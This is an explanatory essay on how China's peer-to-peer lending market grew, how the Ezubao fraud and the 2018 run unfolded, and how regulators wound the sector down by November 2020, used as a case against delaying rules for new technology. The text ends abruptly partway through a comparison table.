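# China's peer-to-peer lending collapse and the case against "develop first, regulate later"

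## What was P2P lending in China, and why was it allowed to grow?

In peer-to-peer (P2P) lending (网贷), individuals lend to other individuals or to small firms through an online platform instead of a bank. The British company Zopa started the business in 2005, and Prosper and Lending Club followed in the United States. China's first well-known platform, Paipaidai (拍拍贷), opened in Shanghai in 2007. Within a decade China had the world's largest P2P market, with thousands of platforms. It had no rules written for them until July 2015. Many platforms turned out to be frauds, many others could not pay their lenders, and after a long official clean-up none was left operating by mid-November 2020. The episode now comes up in Chinese arguments about how long a government should wait before setting binding rules for a new technology, including artificial intelligence.

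### One loan, step by step

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to borrow 10,000 yuan for a year. She applies on a platform's website. The platform checks her identity, estimates how likely she is to repay from data such as her sales record on an online marketplace, and lists her request with an interest rate and a credit grade. Twenty people each lend her 500 yuan. The loan contract is directly between her and the lenders. The platform charges a fee, passes on her repayments and chases her if she falls behind. If she defaults, each lender loses up to 500 yuan, while the platform keeps its fee and loses only some reputation.

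A platform that works this way is an information intermediary, which matches lenders with borrowers and bears no loan losses itself. A bank is a credit intermediary. It lends out the money it takes in and owes its depositors their money whether or not borrowers repay. Sheng Songcheng's *P2P暴雷之根本在于信息中介和信用中介的混淆* (roughly, "P2P blew up because people confused information and credit intermediaries") gives Lending Club as a clear example of an information intermediary. The company collects a fee when two strangers agree on a loan, and its contracts leave it with no liability for defaults, so defaults cannot bankrupt it. To survive defaults, Sheng writes, a credit intermediary needs adequate capital, provisions for bad loans, reserves and collateral, and P2P companies had none of these.

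Even the basic arrangement has weaknesses. *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with people in the Chinese industry in 2017 and 2018, notes that a platform has a reason to accept weak borrowers, because its fee income rises with the volume of loans while the losses fall on others. Lenders also usually do not know who the borrower is, so they have no practical way to collect if the platform fails.

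### From matching lenders to guaranteeing loans

Few Chinese platforms stayed with this model. In *P2P 网贷监管模式研究* (a study of how to regulate P2P lending), Peng Bing surveyed the industry in 2014 and found only a handful of pure information intermediaries. Most of the rest guaranteed the lenders' principal, and often the interest too. Some platforms made the guarantee themselves, some set aside a reserve fund for defaults, and others brought in a guarantee company or a small-loan company. When a borrower defaulted, the guarantor paid the lenders and took over the claim. Peng observed that this left lenders with no reason to study borrowers, since all that mattered was whether the guarantor could pay.

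Platforms also split long loans into short products. In one common version, a person closely tied to the platform made the loan first, and the platform then sold pieces of it to the public in various sizes and terms. In another, the platform advertised a large, long loan as a series of small, short ones. If a borrower needs money for two years and each product lasts three months, the platform must find new lenders seven times before the loan falls due. Funding long loans with money that lenders can withdraw sooner is called maturity mismatch, and it works only while new lenders keep coming.

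Platforms that ran fund pools moved even further from matching lenders with borrowers. In *Wait-and-See or Whack-a-Mole*, Xu, Taylor and Ren describe platforms that sold investment products, or gathered money first and looked for borrowers afterwards, so that lenders' money flowed into an account the platform controlled. Lenders in a pool have no claim on any particular loan. A fintech executive in Shenzhen told Chen, Deakin and colleagues about a similar business, in which a well-known company was banking without a banking licence. It lent to thousands of borrowers at 30% a year, bundled the claims, sold them to savers at 10% and kept the difference to cover the risk.

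Many platforms made this move partly because lenders wanted it. Credit records in China were poor, and people were wary of lending to strangers based only on what a website told them. *Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (Chen, Kavuri and Milne, 2021) names Paipaidai as an example of a pure information intermediary. Yet in a survey of Paipaidai's users for *The rise of peer-to-peer lending in China* (2015), a report from the global accountants' body ACCA, 72% of lenders named the platform's loan security guarantee as a factor in their bids, as many as named the borrower's credit rating. The other reason was profit. The same Shenzhen executive thought that any platform earning only matching fees was "doomed", because others earned the interest margin while the platform was blamed for defaults.

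### How fast the market grew

P2P lending stayed small until 2011. A crisis in the informal lending market of Wenzhou began in April of that year and peaked in September. Private firms in the city had long borrowed through family and business ties, often with little paperwork. Chen, Kavuri and Milne date the real surge in P2P lending to 2012, after the crisis had damaged small firms' usual source of credit.

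The table shows two series, one from Wangdai Zhijia (网贷之家), a Chinese website that tracked the industry, and one from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre. Wangdai Zhijia's platform count covers platforms operating at the end of each year. Both lending columns give the year's total lending, not the amount outstanding. The figures come from Chen, Kavuri and Milne, except Wangdai Zhijia's 2017 total, which comes from Chen, Deakin and colleagues.

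| Year | Platforms operating (Wangdai Zhijia) | Lending, $bn (Wangdai Zhijia) | Lending, $bn (Cambridge Centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50 | 0.5 | – |
| 2012 | 200 | 3.2 | – |
| 2013 | 800 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| 2014 | 1,575 | 37.9 | 23.8 |
| 2015 | 2,595 | 147.3 | 97.6 |
| 2016 | 2,448 | 309.6 | 201.3 |
| 2017 | – | 415 | 327.8 |

The often-repeated 60-fold growth between 2013 and 2017 comes from the Cambridge figures. The tracker's figures show about 26-fold growth because they start from nearly three times as much lending in 2013. Another Chinese data firm, cited by Peng, estimated 2013 lending at about 110 billion yuan ($18 billion). This is close to the tracker's number, so the 60-fold figure is probably due in part to a low starting figure. In both series, China was far ahead of every other country. The Cambridge figure for the United States in 2017 is $17.3 billion. By the tracker's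 count, the number of lenders rose from 250,000 in 2013 to 13.75 million in 2016.

Platform counts vary more, mostly because sources include different things. Guo Feng (2016), in *金融央地关系视角下的 P2P 网络借贷监管* (on central and local roles in regulating P2P lending), worked from a list of 4,411 platforms as of April 2016, but 1,101 were already in trouble. Xu and colleagues write of "more than 5,000", which makes sense only if it includes platforms long since closed. TechNode, a site covering Chinese technology, reported over 2,000 services in November 2012, ten times the tracker's figure for that year. It also reported 20 billion yuan of lending, almost exactly the tracker's volume, so the disagreement must be over what counts as a platform.

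Caixin Global's *Fintech Focus* (2018) reports more than 3,300 platforms operating at the peak in late 2015, while the table gives 2,595. Both figures come from Wangdai Zhijia, and this gap is harder to explain. Platforms did not have to register as P2P lenders in these years, so Peng warned that every count was incomplete.

### Why the state held back

The Chinese state normally controls finance tightly, but it left P2P lending without specific rules for eight years. It may have done so because P2P lending seemed to give small firms the credit they couldn't get from banks. State-owned banks preferred to lend to state-owned and large private companies. In a survey that Chen, Kavuri and Milne cite, only 14% of small firms had a bank loan or credit line, although small and medium-sized firms produced about 60% of national output and provided 70% of employment. Earlier government attempts to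 get credit to them had largely failed.

Savers were also frustrated, because official ceilings kept deposit rates low, at times below inflation. Banks paid around 3.3%, while more than 60% of platforms offered between 12% and 24%. P2P lending promised to connect these savers with frustrated borrowers at no cost to the treasury.

How much of the money reached small firms is uncertain. Peng thought business loans made up most of the market, while ACCA put their share at 20% to 40%, based on interviews with platforms.

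Official statements encouraged internet finance. In 2013 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee that set the direction of economic reform, made wider access to finance a policy goal. In 2014 the governments of Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangsu included internet finance in their annual work reports. A year later 15 provincial governments did so. Guo found that nearly all of them wrote about promoting it, and only Guangdong and Chongqing stressed keeping it in order.

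It was also unclear who should supervise the platforms. A platform could register as an ordinary company, with as little as one yuan of capital according to Sheng. In Guo's data, about half of the 3,932 platforms with a recorded industry had registered under leasing and business services, and only a fifth under finance. Financial regulators did not consider platforms financial institutions because they had no financial licence, while local governments thought supervising them was not their job because they did financial business.

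Local governments also had little to gain from regulating platforms strictly. A platform brought business to the place where it registered, while its losses fell on people all over the country. Guo gives the example of Niwodai, a Shanghai platform that had only 4.9% of its borrowers and 34.5% of its lenders in the city.

Chen, Kavuri and Milne think that officials ignored the industry before 2012 because it was tiny, then deliberately left it alone so that it could grow into a source of credit for small firms. They add that officials misjudged the danger, assuming that the sector was so small compared with the banks that the state could, at worst, shut it down. A local official in Wenzhou told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that even in 2015 the China Banking Regulatory Commission, the national bank regulator, knew little about what the platforms were doing.

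Ignorance cannot fully explain why officials let the industry grow, though. By the summer of 2014 the same commission had reportedly drafted four principles: platforms were to act only as intermediaries, give no guarantees of their own, run no fund pools and take no illegal deposits from the public. Officials had identified the dangerous practices a year before they issued any rules.

The industry was still subject to some existing law. Under a 2010 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, an individual who raised 200,000 yuan or more from the public without approval, or took money from 30 or more people, could face prosecution. Peng thought P2P lending was by its nature close to illegal fundraising. He still wanted regulators to give it room to operate because it met a need that banks did not, and he warned that a flat ban on guarantees would outlaw most of the industry.

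### Two policy phrases and a defence of waiting

"Develop first, regulate later" (先发展后规范, or 先发展后治理) means letting a new industry grow before setting binding rules for it. The official principle today is called inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管). Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* (on the legal logic of the principle in the digital economy), defines it as giving new kinds of business the time and room they need for trial and error, while intervening when, and as much as, the risk to the public warrants. The idea appeared in a State Council document in May 2016 and the full phrase in January 2017, after the years of tolerance for P2P lending.

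Under "develop first, regulate later", regulators wait for an industry to mature, whereas under the newer principle they are supposed to monitor it from the start and intervene when the risk justifies it, even if the industry is still young. Some local governments give new types of firm an observation period of one or two years. Liu interprets the principle as requiring regulators to act before that period ends if a firm crosses a safety line. He considers P2P lending a case of too much inclusion and too little prudence.

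But he concedes that nobody has an objective test for how much room is enough, and he attributes the success of WeChat, the messaging and payments app, to the same willingness to wait and see. Without such a test, a regulator who is watching can look much the same from outside as one who is doing nothing, at least for the first few years.

Some people in the industry supported the lack of regulation at the time. In *Vague does it*, written before any formal rules existed, Joe Zhang praised the authorities for resisting the urge to regulate. He was chief strategy officer of a Shanghai P2P firm, so he had an interest in light regulation, but his argument had some merit. He had earlier run a microcredit company, and he blamed rules dating from 2008 for leaving that industry with thousands of small lenders that could not grow. He wrote that six years later almost everyone could see the fault,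 yet the rules were still hard to change. He argued that P2P platforms merely helped private individuals make loans that were already legal, and should face rules no heavier than those for matchmakers or estate agents. He added that elaborate American regulation had not stopped Bernard Madoff.

Zhang went further in a later interview, *Wild East has its advantages*, saying that "China's regulatory regime for fintech is simply the best in the world" and that he was happy for people to call it the "Wild East". Hundreds of platforms had shut by then, which he saw as the market doing the regulators' work. He was willing to let even Ponzi schemes (frauds that pay earlier investors with later investors' money) flourish, because he thought adults learn from losing money.

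He is right that early rules are hard to undo. His comparison with matchmakers is much weaker, because it fits only an information intermediary. Most platforms were promising to cover failed loans, which is like a matchmaker promising compensation for a failed marriage. "Buyer beware" also requires buyers who expect to bear their own losses. The head of one Beijing fintech company told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that Chinese investors always presumed the government would make a platform pay them back if it defaulted.

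## How did Ezubao and other platforms fail?

That trust in the state helped Ezubao (e租宝), the platform behind the industry's best-known fraud. The Yucheng Group, based in the eastern province of Anhui, launched it in July 2014. According to KrASIA's *Investors in Ponzi scheme Ezubao finally get 35% of their money back*, it promised 9% to 14.6% a year on money locked up for three, six or twelve months. Most banks paid just under 2% on a one-year deposit in 2016, so Ezubao's rates were roughly five to seven times higher. But many other P2P platforms promised as much or more, so the rate alone would not have looked suspicious. The money would supposedly go to companies leasing equipment, and their lease payments would cover the returns.

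Ezubao advertised on China Central Television, the state broadcaster, and Lam (2016) credits those adverts with building its reputation. According to a Shanghai prosecutor in Zhejiang Online (2016), Ezubao found its investors through hired staff and shopfronts, not through the internet.

This may explain why a public warning had so little effect. Before the collapse, the tracking website Wangdai Zhijia published an analysis of the companies that Ezubao listed as borrowers. More than 97% had changed their legal representative (the person who can sign for a company) about 30 days before their loan request appeared. Many had also raised their registered capital from a few hundred thousand yuan to 20 or 30 million. One would expect these changes if someone were taking over small firms and presenting them as large borrowers. The prosecutor thought that genuine online investors would have reacted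 to such news, but the money kept coming in.

### How Ezubao invented its borrowers

Yucheng's chairman, Ding Ning, later said that the company had spent more than 800 million yuan on corporate information to invent its projects, according to Space War's *China arrests 21 over $7.6 bn Ponzi scam*. Yong Lei, a risk controller at a Yucheng subsidiary, said 95% of the listed projects were fake. State media carried both statements while the men were under arrest, and rights groups abroad condemn such confessions as violating the right to a fair trial. But police also found that only one of the 207 companies Ezubao claimed to have lent to had borrowed from it, and Wangdai Zhijia's analysis was independent of the investigation.

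Ding also admitted using invented project companies to pass cash back to accounts linked to his own firms, Asia Times reported. He put his personal spending at about 1.5 billion yuan. The court found that most of the money went on luxury gifts, salaries, purchases of sales firms and returns to some investors, according to China Daily's *Beijing court upholds high-profile P2P fraud verdict* (2017).

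Police closed the platform in December 2015 after learning that its executives were moving money and planning to flee. The executives had reportedly buried financial records near the company's headquarters, and Hong Kong Free Press reports that police needed two excavators and 20 hours to dig them up. On 14 January 2016, police detained 21 people, including Ding. Caixin Global's *Executives among Those Held over 50 Bln Yuan Scam, Xinhua Says* (2016) reports that the state news agency Xinhua announced the detentions on 31 January. Newspapers abroad carried the story the next day.

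On 12 September 2017 a Beijing court sentenced Ding Ning and his brother Ding Dian to life in prison. It gave another 24 employees three to 15 years and fined the two Yucheng companies that ran Ezubao 1.9 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *Court Sentences Former Executives of Online Lender to Life Imprisonment* (2017). A higher court rejected the appeals that November.

### How much Ezubao raised and how much investors lost

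According to the first official figures, reported by Xinhua, Ezubao took in more than 50 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) from about 900,000 investors. Many later accounts present this sum as the loss rather than the amount raised. By November 2016, police estimated that Ezubao had raised over 58 billion yuan and that nearly 37 billion was in default, according to China Daily's *Billions recovered from high-profile P2P fraud case in China* (2016).

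Prosecutors gave the most detailed figures a month later in their indictment, which Zhejiang Online's *北京检方对"e租宝"案提起公诉 丁宁等涉集资诈骗罪* (2016) reports. Ezubao and Sesame Financial, a smaller platform under the same owners, had raised 76.2 billion yuan, including money that investors had been repaid and then reinvested. Without reinvested money, the total was 59.8 billion, of which just over 38 billion was unpaid when the scheme collapsed. In reports of the sentencing, Asia Times gave the prosecutors' 59.8 billion and 38 billion, while Caixin Global still used Xinhua's figure of more than 50 billion. The reported number of investors stayed at about 900,000.

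So roughly 22 billion yuan had gone back to investors before the collapse, much of it presumably other investors' money. By late 2016, police had recovered more than 10 billion yuan in assets, including 187 kilograms of gold and some helicopters. Victims could register their losses in July and August 2019 (Zhao, 2019, *Government Asks Victims of P2P Fraud Case to Register for Compensation*), and in January 2020 the court began paying back about 35%. If that means 35% of the unpaid 38 billion, investors recovered about 13 billion and lost about 25 billion. That loss is half the figure people usually quote for the fraud, but it still averages more than 27,000 yuan per investor.

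### A Ponzi scheme and a run, in numbers

A hypothetical scheme takes in 100 million yuan, promises 12% a year and makes no loans. It spends 20 million on adverts, salaries and villas. After a year it owes investors 112 million and holds 80 million, so it needs 32 million of new money to pay everyone.

If all the investors leave their money in, the scheme survives, but its shortfall grows. After a second year of the same spending, it owes about 125 million and holds 60 million, leaving it 65 million short. New deposits only delay its failure, because each one is also a new debt that grows by 12% a year.

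Suppose, again with invented figures, that a platform lends 100 million yuan to real borrowers, who must repay it after a year. The platform funds these loans by selling one-month products to lenders. After the first month, 30% of the lenders decide not to renew. The platform must find 30 million yuan to repay them, eleven months before any borrower has to repay.

The loans on a platform that freezes withdrawals may all be good. If the borrowers eventually repay, every lender gets their money back, only late. A Ponzi scheme can't repay everyone this way because it has no borrowers. Lenders usually can't tell which of the two they are dealing with, since in both cases the platform stops paying.

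Many platforms were somewhere in between, with real loans but also a promise to cover the bad ones. If 5 million yuan of the loans in the second example go bad and the platform's reserve fund holds 3 million, the platform is 2 million short even if nobody panics. According to *Thought Leadership Brief #61* from HKUST IEMS, a research institute at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, a few defaults could empty a small reserve, and lenders then tended to lose faith in the guarantee and rush to withdraw.

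A pure information intermediary cannot suffer a run, because its lenders have no right to their money until the loan falls due. Martin Chorzempa, a researcher at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, made this point in *A Run on Peer-to-Peer Platforms Shouldn’t Be Possible*, which he wrote for Caixin Global in August 2018, during a run on Chinese peer-to-peer platforms.

### The summer of 2018

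Ezubao's collapse did not stop the industry's growth. Wangdai Zhijia counted more than 1,700 platforms that closed in 2016 after failing to repay investors, but there was no general panic, and outstanding loans grew by 43% in the year to June 2018.

Failures then jumped, with Wangdai Zhijia finding 10 troubled platforms in May and 63 in June, according to TechNode's *The rise and fall of China’s online P2P lending* (2018). Wangdai Zhijia counts a platform as troubled if it has difficulty paying investors, if police are investigating it or if its owners have fled with the money. By 12 August, the total since the start of June had reached 243. Chorzempa put the total at 268 later that month, about 15% of all operating platforms.

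Other counts differ somewhat. The research firm Yingcan Group found 80 failures in June, but it included platforms that had moved into other businesses. Yang Fei, a researcher at the state-owned bank ICBC, counted 118 closures in the first 20 days of July, compared with about 20 a month from January to May. China Banking News reported that he also noted that some of the troubled platforms were large, reputable and several years old.

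Platforms ran into several problems within a few months. Tighter credit and a weakening economy, especially in real estate, made the companies that borrowed from them more likely to default, according to McKinsey's *What today's shake-out in China's peer-to-peer lending market means for fintech*. Platforms also did not know whether they would be allowed to continue. The government had started a registration process in December 2017 but had not said when they could register. The head of the lender China Rapid Finance told Reuters that many platforms chose to shut before a compliance deadline of 30 June, and that these closures frightened lenders elsewhere (NDTV, *Beijing Struggles To Defuse Anger Over China's Peer-To-Peer Loan Crisis*, 2018).

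In mid-June the head of the banking regulator, Guo Shuqing, also warned savers that a promised return above 8% was probably very dangerous, and that above 10% they should be prepared to lose everything. The average P2P loan was above that second threshold, with a yield of 10.2% in the first half of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Panic Roils China's Peer-to-Peer Lenders*. Chorzempa thinks the warning did particular damage because people had believed until then that the government would rescue them. These causes came so close together that it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

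Once lenders were nervous, a rumour could be enough to shut a platform. Some investors on one platform, Lqgapp, complained in online chatrooms that they were having trouble getting repaid. A flood of withdrawal requests followed, and in July the platform suspended operations, owing about 5 billion yuan to 220,000 people. It said it would "attempt" to repay them over three years. Another platform, Qian88, cited investor panic as one of its reasons for closing.

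The panic could also damage loans that had looked sound. Many borrowers had been repaying one platform with a new loan from another, which kept recorded defaults low. Chorzempa compared them to American homeowners in 2008 who had counted on refinancing their mortgages. As platforms closed, these borrowers had fewer places to borrow, so a run on one platform could cause losses at others. In July alone, the number of active investors fell by about 20% and outstanding loans dropped from over 1.3 trillion yuan to under 1 trillion.

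The same wave also exposed alleged frauds. Caixin Global's *Investment Firm Boss Flees China After Allegedly Raising $5.7 Billion Illegally* (2018) reported that the controller of Zillion Holdings, an investment company, had fled the country. Shanghai police said the company had illegally raised over 38 billion yuan through P2P platforms and other channels. That is the amount raised, so it isn't directly comparable to the 38 billion yuan that Ezubao left unpaid.

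### The protests

Lenders first went to the platforms' offices. David Gao, who had lent 1 million yuan through a Hangzhou platform, travelled 700 miles with other investors and found the office deserted. Hangzhou officials turned two of the city's largest sports stadiums into temporary complaint centres, and victims filled them.

Other lenders turned to the central government. They used chat groups to plan a demonstration for 6 August outside the banking regulator's headquarters in Beijing. One organiser told the South China Morning Post (2018) that at least 8,000 investors had reached the city, a number the newspaper could not immediately verify. Police stopped the protest before it began. They detained some organisers before dawn, took others off trains to Beijing and, when people arrived, bused them to a holding centre for petitioners. Some would-be protesters had to give fingerprints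 and blood samples. Mainland media did not report any of it.

One of the people police detained was Peter Wang, who worked at a car repair shop in Beijing. He and his family had put their life savings of 7 million yuan into two platforms that closed, and had recovered nothing. "We are financial refugees, not mobsters," he told Reuters.

### How many platforms were frauds?

The best breakdown of why platforms failed comes from HKUST IEMS, which sorted 6,292 collapses from the industry's whole history by recorded reason. Counts marked "about" are calculated from the percentages.

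| Recorded reason | Platforms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owner closed the platform | about 2,540 | 40.4% |
| Owner absconded | 1,219 | 19.4% |
| Liquidity problem | about 1,170 | 18.5% |
| Stopped operating | about 865 | 13.8% |
| Investigation for possible fraud | 397 | 6.3% |
| Transition | about 100 | 1.6% |

In about 26% of the collapses, the owner absconded or the platform was investigated for fraud. This is a reasonable first estimate of the share of frauds, but it could be too low or too high. A platform listed as having a "liquidity problem" may have been a Ponzi scheme that nobody investigated, and an owner who fled may have run a real lending business until it couldn't meet withdrawals.

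Runs are even harder to count. The closest category, platforms with liquidity problems (18.5%), also includes those that were short of cash because their loans had gone bad.

Up to 42% of exits could have been orderly, if every closure by an owner and every transition was. The data do not show whether lenders on those platforms got their money back. Totals for the same period can also differ widely. McKinsey counted 300 platforms going out of business in the first half of 2018, nearly twice the number that Yang's monthly figures imply, and quiet closures may account for much of the gap.

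The number of failed platforms is also a poor measure of how much money went unpaid, because most of them were small. The same brief lists 30 collapses that each left more than 1 billion yuan unpaid, about 224 billion in total. Ezubao accounts for a sixth of that. Seven of the 30 happened in July 2018.

He and Li (2020), in *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms*, compared platforms that went bankrupt with those whose owners ran off with the money. Platforms were less likely to fail in either way if they were large, had a listed company as a major shareholder or disclosed more. Owners of failing platforms were also much less likely to run off just before a major political event, which suggests that many could choose when to disappear and considered how closely the authorities were watching.

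## How was the sector closed, and was late regulation to blame?

The authorities had started writing rules for the industry five months before police closed Ezubao. On 18 July 2015, the central bank and nine other ministries and commissions issued guidelines on internet finance. According to CKGSB, a Beijing business school, these gave each type of business a regulator, and online lending went to the China Banking Regulatory Commission. But the guidelines left open most of what the platforms could do. They described internet finance as still essentially finance, with the usual risks, but called for "moderately relaxed" regulation because it was new. Xu and colleagues think this vagueness gave illegal businesses room to carry on.

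### What the rules required

Detailed draft rules appeared in December 2015. In April 2016, before they were final, the State Council (China's cabinet) began a nationwide clean-up of internet finance that was supposed to take one year. Platforms now had to keep customers' money at a commercial bank or another financial institution.

The China Banking Regulatory Commission issued the first binding rules, the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Business Activities*, on 17 August 2016 with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the internet regulator. The measures restricted platforms to acting as information intermediaries and banned 13 activities, including taking deposits and guaranteeing principal or interest. One person could borrow at most 200,000 yuan through one platform and 1 million across all platforms, while the limits for a company were 1 million and 5 million. Every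 platform, old or new, had to register with the local financial regulator and get a telecommunications permit.

These limits were far above the 10,000 yuan a shopkeeper might borrow, but they could restrict loans to property developers. One fintech executive told Chen, Deakin and colleagues in 2017 that the limits would be "devastating" for many platforms.

Three sets of guidelines added detail on registration, custody of lenders' money and disclosure. The last, in August 2017, required platforms to tell lenders about the borrower and share the platform's assessment of the loan's risk. Wang Jingyi (2020), in *P2P给我们带来了哪些教训* (roughly, "What lessons has P2P taught us?"), treats the framework as complete from that month. Regulators also capped the yearly cost of a loan, including fees, at 36%, according to Caixin's *The Fall of Peer-to-Peer Lending in China* (2018).

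### Why registration never finished

The registration requirement was a substitute for a licence. Peng Bing's *反思互联网金融监管的三种模式* (2018), on three ways of regulating internet finance, explains that the State Council was cutting the number of official permits and would not allow new ones. Regulators therefore asked platforms to register with local governments, then made the conditions so complicated that registration worked as a hidden licence.

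A lawyer told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that a platform in Shenzhen needed approval from seven government departments. More than 20% of its staff had to work in IT, and it had to keep its customers' money at a bank with a subsidiary in the city. That ruled out small banks, which had charged 100,000 to 200,000 yuan a year for the service. Big banks qualified but had little interest in providing it, and charged 1 to 2 million yuan. But the rules set no minimum capital, so another lawyer thought they did little to keep out badly run firms.

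The authorities repeatedly extended the clean-up, which was due to end in March 2017. In December 2017 they told local governments to finish registering platforms by the end of June 2018, but very few platforms had passed by then. In July the central bank said the work would take another one or two years, and in August regulators began a new inspection with a checklist of 108 questions. Some local regulators admitted that they had found almost no platforms that fully complied. Xu and colleagues add that local offices were reluctant to register platforms because they became responsible for any they registered.

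Some borrowers exploited the confusion by taking out loans they did not intend to repay. From August 2018 platforms had to report defaulters to the national clean-up office, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Screws on P2P Debt Dodgers* (2019). By May 2019 Beijing's internet finance association had published the names of more than 120,000 people.

### From registration to exit

In April 2019 a plan for a registration trial leaked to the press. Under the plan, a national platform would need 500 million yuan of paid-up capital and a regional one 50 million. National platforms would also have to hold a general reserve of 3% of their lending and set aside another 6% of each loan to cover lenders' losses. A national platform with 10 billion yuan of loans would need 900 million in reserves and provisions. These are safeguards for credit intermediaries, but the 2016 rules had forbidden platforms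 to act as credit intermediaries.

The government never officially published the plan. By the end of 2019, Hunan, Shandong, Henan and Chongqing had banned peer-to-peer lending, though few platforms had operated there. Li Junfeng, an official at the national banking regulator, said "the main goal is winding down". Platforms could leave the business or become licensed small-loan or consumer finance companies that lent their own money.

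Few platforms could take the second route. In April 2020 Caixin's sources said that no former platform had obtained a small-loan licence unless it or a related company already had one. Lufax, one of the largest platforms, won approval to set up a consumer finance business. Paipaidai, which had stayed closer than most to simply matching borrowers with lenders, switched to funding its loans with institutions' money instead. Institutions funded 62% of its loans in 2019, according to Ren, Fang and Liang's *Reflection on P2P from blooming everywhere to completely returning to zero*. Paipaidai then gave up P2P lending altogether.

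The number of operating platforms fell to 344 by the end of 2019 and to three by early November 2020. On 27 November, Liu Fushou, the regulator's chief lawyer, said that none had operated since mid-November.

That same month the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. Ant's loans through regional banks had filled part of the gap left by P2P lenders. Xu and colleagues interpret the halt as an extension of the clean-up to the biggest firms, while Western newspapers linked it to a speech in which Jack Ma, Ant's controlling shareholder, had criticised the regulators.

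Closing the platforms did not settle their debts. Guo Shuqing, the head of the banking regulator, said in August 2020 that lenders had yet to recover 800 billion yuan, about 60% of all the loans outstanding just before the run of 2018. By the end of February 2021, police had recovered assets worth more than 80 billion yuan, about a tenth of that sum. Wang points out that even more people lost money if one counts those who settled for less than they were owed or accepted shopping vouchers.

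### The case for blaming the delay

Wangdai Zhijia counted 50 platforms operating in 2011. A ban on guarantees that year would have forced a few dozen small firms to change their business. When the ban came in August 2016, there were more than 2,000 platforms, and most of them gave guarantees, so it put most of the industry in breach at once. Peng thinks the measures were so strict because regulators wrote them during a wave of failures.

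Chen, Deakin and colleagues found much support for this view in interviews in 2017 and 2018. A Beijing executive complained that the state had been unwilling to step in even after the first defaults. A Shenzhen lawyer said the people making the rules "don't really understand practice". Most interviewees expected the rules to shrink the industry sharply, as they did. The researchers conclude that a regulator who falls behind can no longer tell honest platforms from Ponzi schemes and unlicensed banks. By 2019, they argue, sorting them would have taken too long and carried too much political risk, so closing them all was almost the only choice left.

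Most of the interviewees worked in or around the industry and had reasons to blame the state. Some wanted earlier supervision but objected to the caps when they came. Still, their accounts of registration fit the official record of missed deadlines.

Xu and colleagues are more critical of the closure. They describe years of "wait-and-see", a short period of general principles, and then "whack-a-mole" from 2016. By May 2018 the clean-up campaign had driven 5,074 organisations out of internet finance, leaving 2,902. But high-cost loans to students spread after the campaign began, and when the authorities acted against those, speculation in digital tokens followed. In their view, such campaigns are hurried and temporary, and regulators chose stability over innovation when they could have tested new products under supervision.

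Xu and colleagues think the regulators overcorrected, while Chen, Deakin and colleagues think the earlier delay in regulating had left them few other options. Both could be right about different platforms. The closure probably ended some businesses that could have survived as information intermediaries, but nobody had a quick way to identify them.

### Rules that nobody enforced

Wang mainly blames the platforms' operators. Regulators had made clear by the end of 2015 that platforms could act only as information intermediaries, but many operators kept acting as credit intermediaries, hoping to become too big or too numerous to punish. They ran fund pools with mismatched maturities and could not cover the losses when the economy weakened at the end of 2017.

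Wang attributes the regulators' failure mostly to the gap between announcing rules and applying them. Platforms lent across the whole country and often mixed several kinds of financial business, while supervision was still divided by region and sector. Wang writes that local regulators were willing to act but lacked the means. Criminal law was the strongest tool in the end, because the people controlling platforms tried hard to repay lenders only when they faced prison.

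This only partly weakens the claim that China had no rules until it was too late, because about 2,600 platforms were already operating when the rules Wang mentions came in. A local office might have been able to supervise five platforms properly, but not 300.

Huang and Wang (2021), in *The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China*, go further and attribute the industry's end to "regulatory dysfunction" rather than business failure. They argue that the central government reacted late and then too harshly, and that it gave local regulators duties without all the powers they needed. The split in responsibilities surely made things worse. But the HKUST IEMS brief on platform failures attributes a large share of them to ordinary causes, such as running short of cash or investors or failing to make a profit, so business failure is hard to rule out as part of the explanation.

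Chen, Hu and Zhang (2023), in *Monitoring Fintech Firms*, tested whether local supervision made a difference. They used 18,044 yearly platform records from 2007 to 2019 and measured the driving distance from each platform's office to its local regulator. A platform 10% farther away was about 10% more likely to collapse. More distant platforms also had more closures linked to fraud and fewer orderly exits.

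A fraudster might choose an office far from the regulator, so two further tests used changes that platforms had not chosen. In October 2016 the Hangzhou government, including its financial regulator, moved offices. Platforms that ended up farther away then collapsed more often than platforms in other cities. Other problems in Hangzhou, which was badly hit in 2018, could also have contributed to this difference. The second test does not rely on one city. When a new subway station opened within a kilometre of a platform, making visits easier, the platform became less likely to collapse.

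Distance also mattered less in cities that spent more on financial supervision, and after August 2016, when the rules made local financial offices clearly responsible for platforms. These results support Wang's emphasis on enforcement and suggest that assigning clear responsibility earlier would have helped, even without detailed lending rules.

Zhou and Xiao (2022), in *Regulatory Experimentation in China's Peer-to-Peer Lending Market*, interpret the whole episode, including the long wait, as a regulatory experiment rather than simple neglect. They divide it into an unregulated period before 2015, an adaptive one until 2017 and an aggressive one after that. Regulators were weighing the economic benefits of innovation against social stability, and they gave stability more weight as losses and protests grew.

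Their account can explain why the officials changed direction. But the early years were a poor experiment, because regulators had no reliable list of platforms and so could not keep track of what they were testing.

### Payments, Britain and the United States

Late regulation alone is not enough to ruin a new industry, because online payments in China were regulated late and did not fail. Payment companies also grew up outside the banks with no rules of their own. Peng describes how the central bank stepped in during 2010, requiring any company that handled payments to get a licence and keep customers' balances at a commercial bank, where it could not spend them. The rule on balances directly addressed the main danger, that a payment company would use its customers' money.

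Britain also waited to regulate P2P lending. Until April 2014 platforms there needed only a consumer credit licence from the Office of Fair Trading, which applied a basic fitness test and did not supervise them continuously. After that they needed authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority, which checked their business model and set rules on client money, promotion and financial resources. The required resources were small, at £1.9 million for a platform with £3 billion of loans.

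The dates in this table come from Xu and colleagues, Peng, Ren and colleagues, and Chen, Deakin and colleagues.

| Industry | First company | Check on new firms before the specific rules | First binding rules made for the industry | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments, China | PayEase, 1999 | None specific | 2010 | 11 years |
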